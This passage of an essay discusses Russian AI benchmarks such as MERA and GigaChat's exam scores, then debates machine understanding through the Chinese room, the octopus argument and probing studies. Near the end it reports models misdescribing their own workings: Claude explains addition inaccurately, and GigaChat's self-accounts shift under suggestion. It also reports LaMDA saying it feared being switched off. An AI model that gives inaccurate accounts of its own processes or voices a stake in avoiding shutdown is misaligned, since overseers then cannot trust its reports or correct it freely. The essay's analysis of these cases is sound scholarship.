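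Sber has a more obvious conflict of interest in a cybersecurity exam from August 2026. Its representatives told CNews that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had beaten the pass mark on a 250-question test by 14%. The graders came from a training centre and Sberbank's own cybersecurity department.

Even an honest test with no leaked questions becomes less useful as models improve. GigaChat-3.1-Ultra missed about four of the 525 school science questions, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. Making a test harder delays this problem less than one might expect. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

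MERA's organisers have responded by replacing tests and adding new ones. MERA's *News* lists separate benchmarks for industry and code in 2025, followed by SWE-MERA, a "dynamic" benchmark for programming. MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026) describes four sets of reasoning problems, which vary widely in how well they resist leaks. One consists of 724 problems from an American mathematics competition going back to 1983, and translating them into Russian gives little protection. Another, MMReD, is much safer because a program generates the questions. The model might read a record of characters moving between rooms over 128 steps and have to combine information from every step.

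Text 2.0 replaced the main text benchmark in September 2026. MERA (2026) acknowledges that the best models had reached or passed the human baseline on several older tests and that the gaps between them were shrinking. The new benchmark has 12 new tests, including tests of humour, regional Russian vocabulary, ambiguous words and the correct use of tools. The organisers now keep the questions private as well as the answers. This prevents the easiest kind of leak, although testing a proprietary model on its maker's servers still requires sending the questions there.

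Text 2.0 also changes how scores are averaged. Within each of its four categories, the organisers take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n task scores. GigaChat-Pro's 0.971 on simple addition and 0.090 on LCS have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of only 0.30. This makes it harder for a developer to offset a very weak task with a strong one. It is an improvement, though readers still need the separate scores to know which task was weak.

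The organisers decided to test the model without additional tools or agent software. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out much of what Sber now advertises. According to CNews, GigaChat 4 works through an environment that gives it access to code, files, search and other models. MERA's organisers plan to cover complete agents separately.

### Beyond text

Most of these tests, like Turing's game, are restricted to writing. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes MERA Multi, which loosens this restriction with 18 tasks that include images, audio and video. The model still only answers questions about recordings that somebody else made.

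Albert Efimov, who also works at Sber, wants to extend tests beyond typed conversation into the physical world. Such tests are appealing because a machine can't find a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen just by choosing the likelier of two sentences, and anyone can see whether it drops the cup.

However, Turing had a reason for hiding the body. A robot may fail in the kitchen because it reasons badly or because its gripper is weak, and the tester can't tell which from the result alone. Physical trials are also slow and hard to repeat exactly, whereas a program can put 430 questions to every model in the same words. Efimov's approach makes most sense for testing whether a machine can do physical work. It would add a lot of expense and noise to a comparison of how well two language models reason.

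## Whether language models understand

Markov told Наука и инновации that LLM agents think "in a certain sense". This claim is open to doubt because he based it on what agents do. Similarly, a model that explains a joke correctly can get full marks on a benchmark, but many people would still deny that it understands the joke.

Markov's answer implies that agents do some of what we call thinking, and that needing tools doesn't disqualify them, any more than needing pen and paper disqualifies a person. It leaves open whether an agent understands what its steps are about. A schoolchild can correctly multiply five-digit numbers by following the rules for carrying digits and shifting rows, without understanding why each row moves one place to the left.

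### Four things "understands" can mean

Whether a language model understands a joke depends on what we mean by "understand". In one joke, a man asks a librarian for books on paranoia, and she whispers, "They're right behind you." A good language model will explain that her reply tells him where the books are and also describes what a paranoid person fears.

Saying that a model understands a joke may only mean that it answers well, which is what benchmarks measure. One good explanation proves little, because the joke is old and the model was probably trained on explanations of it. A better test is to change the details. If the librarian whispers "They're on the second floor," the model should say that the reply is no longer funny. If the man asks for books about ghosts instead, the original reply is funny again, for a slightly different reason. A model that handles these changes has functional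 understanding, since it can use the information it is given, whether or not it experiences anything.

We may also mean that the model represents the scene internally, with something that stands for the librarian, the shelf and the man's fear, and uses this representation to produce the explanation. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* describes an early failure that suggests how a model can give good answers without such a representation. A language model correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who her son was when asked about her by name. A person with the family in mind could usually answer both questions.

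A stricter meaning of "understand" requires a connection between words and the world. "Behind you" refers to a place in a room, and a person who hears it can turn round to look. A model trained only on text can relate "behind" to "in front of", but it cannot see the room.

Understanding a joke may include the experience of finding it funny. People can explain a joke without being amused, and they sometimes laugh before they have worked out why, so even in people this experience and the ability to explain the joke don't always occur together.

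### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that answering well is not enough. He imagined himself in a locked room, receiving notes in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. A rulebook tells him which characters to send back in response to which others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man produces his replies by matching the shapes of characters according to rules.
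2. Chinese speakers outside find the replies as good as a native speaker's.
3. The man understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running a program also transforms symbols by rules, so the program gives it nothing relevant that the man lacks.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

If somebody passed in the librarian joke, the man could return a perfect explanation without knowing that it was a joke. Searle wrote that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that rules govern how the symbols are arranged, but the symbols aren't about anything. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality".

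Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument was mainly about how words connect to what they stand for. Nonzero points out that his paper doesn't mention consciousness, although in 2010 he recalled it as showing that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". People who cite the argument to deny that machines have experiences are using this later version.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese. Mikhailov (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think?*, defends this reply by comparing the man to a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which doesn't understand Chinese either.

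Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that any understanding produced in the man's head would be his. If someone asked him in English what the last note was about, he would have no idea, even though the memorised rules would let him answer the same question perfectly in Chinese. We would expect this if two separate systems shared one head.

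The story also relies on our intuitions about a process nobody can picture. A typical language model with 12 billion parameters needs roughly 24 billion additions and multiplications per token. At one operation per second, the man would need about 760 years for each token. That slowness is a reason to distrust our sense of what such a system could or couldn't understand, though Searle could fairly reply that it changes nothing in principle.

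The systems reply blocks Searle's conclusion but gives no positive reason to think that the room understands. Nonzero finds one in the way language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In a simplified version with two numbers, for deadliness and speed, a tiger might be (10, 10), a rattlesnake (8, 3) and a scorpion (5, 2). The rattlesnake is then closer to the scorpion, at a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, than to the tiger, at √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. A real model learns thousands of such dimensions during training, and words with similar meanings tend to end up close together.

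Nonzero concludes that Searle's argument is dead because his rulebook contained no such map of meanings. This is too quick, because the man could also run a language model. His rules would tell him to multiply long lists of numbers, and he would no more know which list stood for a tiger than he knew what the characters meant. The map gives the systems reply some of the positive evidence it lacked, but it can't show that the man's ignorance is irrelevant.

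### Whether text alone can supply meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 that doesn't depend on what a person in a room would notice. They distinguish form, the visible or audible side of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to something a speaker wants to convey with it. What speakers want to convey concerns things outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. Bender told TIME that anyone who hopes a system will learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

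They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable through which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages. The octopus is brilliant at statistics and learns what usually follows what. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with real animals or objects.

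The prediction about the bear looks much weaker now that chatbots can give sensible advice on such emergencies. The octopus only overheard two people, while a language model is trained on text by an enormous number of writers, including many who describe bears and sticks. Training on text can therefore produce far better answers than the story suggests, though Bender and Koller could still say that the system has learned only form.

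SecurityLab (2026), in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI Intelligent at All?"), reports Bender's view that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people who read coherent text automatically assume that somebody's thoughts lie behind it. ELIZA's users did this. Her view explains why we might be fooled, but we would read the text in the same way if the model did understand it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, suspects that sceptics such as Bender can't say how humans attach meaning to words, and so can't say what machines lack. It is fair to ask them for an explanation, but not knowing how people do it is no evidence that models do it too.

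Another reply is that many models no longer learn from text alone. Nonzero gives the example of pointing a phone camera at an apple: the model names the fruit and can suggest desserts to make with it. Bender and Koller allow for this, since their argument covers only systems trained on form. Markov described vision-language-action models to Наука и инновации. These models combine language, sight and a robot's movements in one space of internal representations, and he regards them as the first visible path to truly universal robots. Such a robot could hear "right behind you", turn round and find the shelf.

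Searle rejected an early version of this reply too. He argued that a camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless symbols. But light reaches a human brain only as nerve impulses, which have no inherent meaning either. If impulses can connect a person's words with apples, Searle needs a further reason why a camera's signals can't do the same for a machine.

### Looking inside the models

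Experiments can partly answer how much a network can learn from form alone. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, using only lists of moves from millions of games. They gave it neither the rules nor any information about the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

The researchers then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself. When the researchers changed the internal numbers so that a disc appeared to have switched colour, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was evidently using its representation of the board to predict moves.

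This is strong evidence that predicting text-like sequences can produce an internal model of whatever generated them. It is weaker evidence about connecting words to the world, because the network recovered the layout and state of the board but could not infer from what it learned that Othello is played with discs on a table.

Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model, they found activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which suggests that the model was not relying only on a remembered association between Dallas and Austin.

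The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a model that takes this step for capitals may still rely on memorised phrases elsewhere. In a comparable experiment on the librarian joke, researchers would look for both readings of "right behind you" in the model and suppress the frightening one. If the model then explained the whisper as ordinary directions, we would have good evidence that it had used both readings to get the joke.

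### Mikhailov's case for functional understanding

Mikhailov, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, accepts that language models understand in the functional sense. He thinks the important gap is in how their words refer to things. To a model, he writes, "apple" is a vector defined by its relations to words such as "fruit", "garden" and "Newton". A person also knows how an apple tastes and how heavy it feels. He expects this gap to cause errors in spatial, physical and causal reasoning that will remain even in larger models. That forecast is more convincing for models trained on text than for those Markov describes, which learn from sight and movement.

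Experience matters much less to Markov's argument, because he denies that thought needs consciousness. He draws on a 1712 letter in which Leibniz calls music a hidden exercise in arithmetic by a soul that doesn't know it is counting. If our own thinking is largely hidden from us, then knowing what it feels like to think can't settle whether a machine thinks. This is a good argument against relying on introspection, but a weaker one for the claim that thought can occur with no consciousness at all, since Leibniz's listener consciously enjoys the music.

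Mikhailov also argues that brains and transformers perform the same general kind of computation, a step-by-step reduction of uncertainty. According to the theory of the brain he favours, it constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He compares this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each earlier token matters to the current one. The weight given to token j is

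wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is a vector describing the information sought for the current token, kⱼ is a vector describing the information available from token j, and d is the number of components in each. The formula measures how well q matches each kⱼ and turns the results into shares that add up to one. Training, not this formula, compares predictions with what actually happened and adjusts the model's parameters to make the real next token more probable. The likeness to the brain is therefore closer during training than during use.

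Mikhailov stresses that a model's parameters stay fixed in use and that it can't check its statements against reality. He makes an exception for agents, which reduces this limitation for the systems Markov was asked about. An agent that runs a faulty program gets an error message and can correct itself. Mikhailov still leaves open whether reducing uncertainty without a body to test the results is enough to count as thinking.

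Mikhailov and Markov both mention that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Mikhailov treats language models' far higher energy use as a symptom of a different architecture, while Markov calls it an engineering limit that people will probably overcome. The difference seems irrelevant to understanding, since a model that used only 20 watts would explain the joke no better.

### Five researchers and the word "intelligence"

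The disagreement is wider over intelligence. In SecurityLab's account of Sara Talpos's interviews with five researchers for the magazine Undark, Bender disputes that language models connect words with meaning and sees no convincing sign that they think. She also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Markov makes a similar point about the variety of AI techniques, but uses it to argue against a single AI law.

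The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned about whether a model can use its knowledge in an unfamiliar situation. ChatGPT might tell someone with a broken dishwasher to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one is meant, but the model that wrote the instruction may not be able to follow it. Mitchell doubts both the model's connection to the world and its ability to answer well, and an experiment that put a robot in front of the dishwasher could resolve that doubt. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argues that we still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

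Anima Anandkumar, another computer scientist, defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. Current AI already does both, so she sees no reason to deny that it is intelligent. Her example is a weather model she helped to develop, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. This example concerns performance, so Bender could accept that the model's forecasts are accurate without agreeing that it understands weather.

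The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single ability. A child who spends hours dropping things to see what happens is exploring, which differs from pursuing a goal efficiently and can even interfere with it. On her view, a model might be excellent at explaining jokes but poor at discovering something nobody has written down. It is therefore more useful to judge a model's abilities separately than to judge its intelligence as a whole.

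### Asking GigaChat

In *Cognitive Mechanisms of Large Language Models*, Martynenko (2025) asked GigaChat, Sber's chatbot, whether it had true understanding. GigaChat answered that it did not, and added that it had no sensations or inner experience. Martynenko concludes that GigaChat interprets information and adapts to context well, but lacks developed self-awareness and subjective experience.

His conclusion may be right, but the conversation can't support it. GigaChat's description of itself changed with the questions. Its replies first described it as lacking semantics in the human sense, then as working with both semantics and syntax after Martynenko suggested this. They also described it as selecting suitable answers from a database, which is not how a language model produces text.

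Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake in Anthropic's research. When it added 36 and 59, one internal process estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which didn't match its own calculation.

A chatbot's claims to have experiences are no better evidence than its denials. Martynenko recalls Google's LaMDA, which told the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 that it was a person at heart and feared being switched off. Chatbots like LaMDA learn from human writing about minds, and their developers' training can push such answers in either direction. To tell whether a chatbot has experiences, we would need to know which processes produce experience and then look for them in the machine. The neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin told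 a Moscow conference in 2024 that scientists disagree about machine consciousness partly because their theories of consciousness are still underdeveloped.
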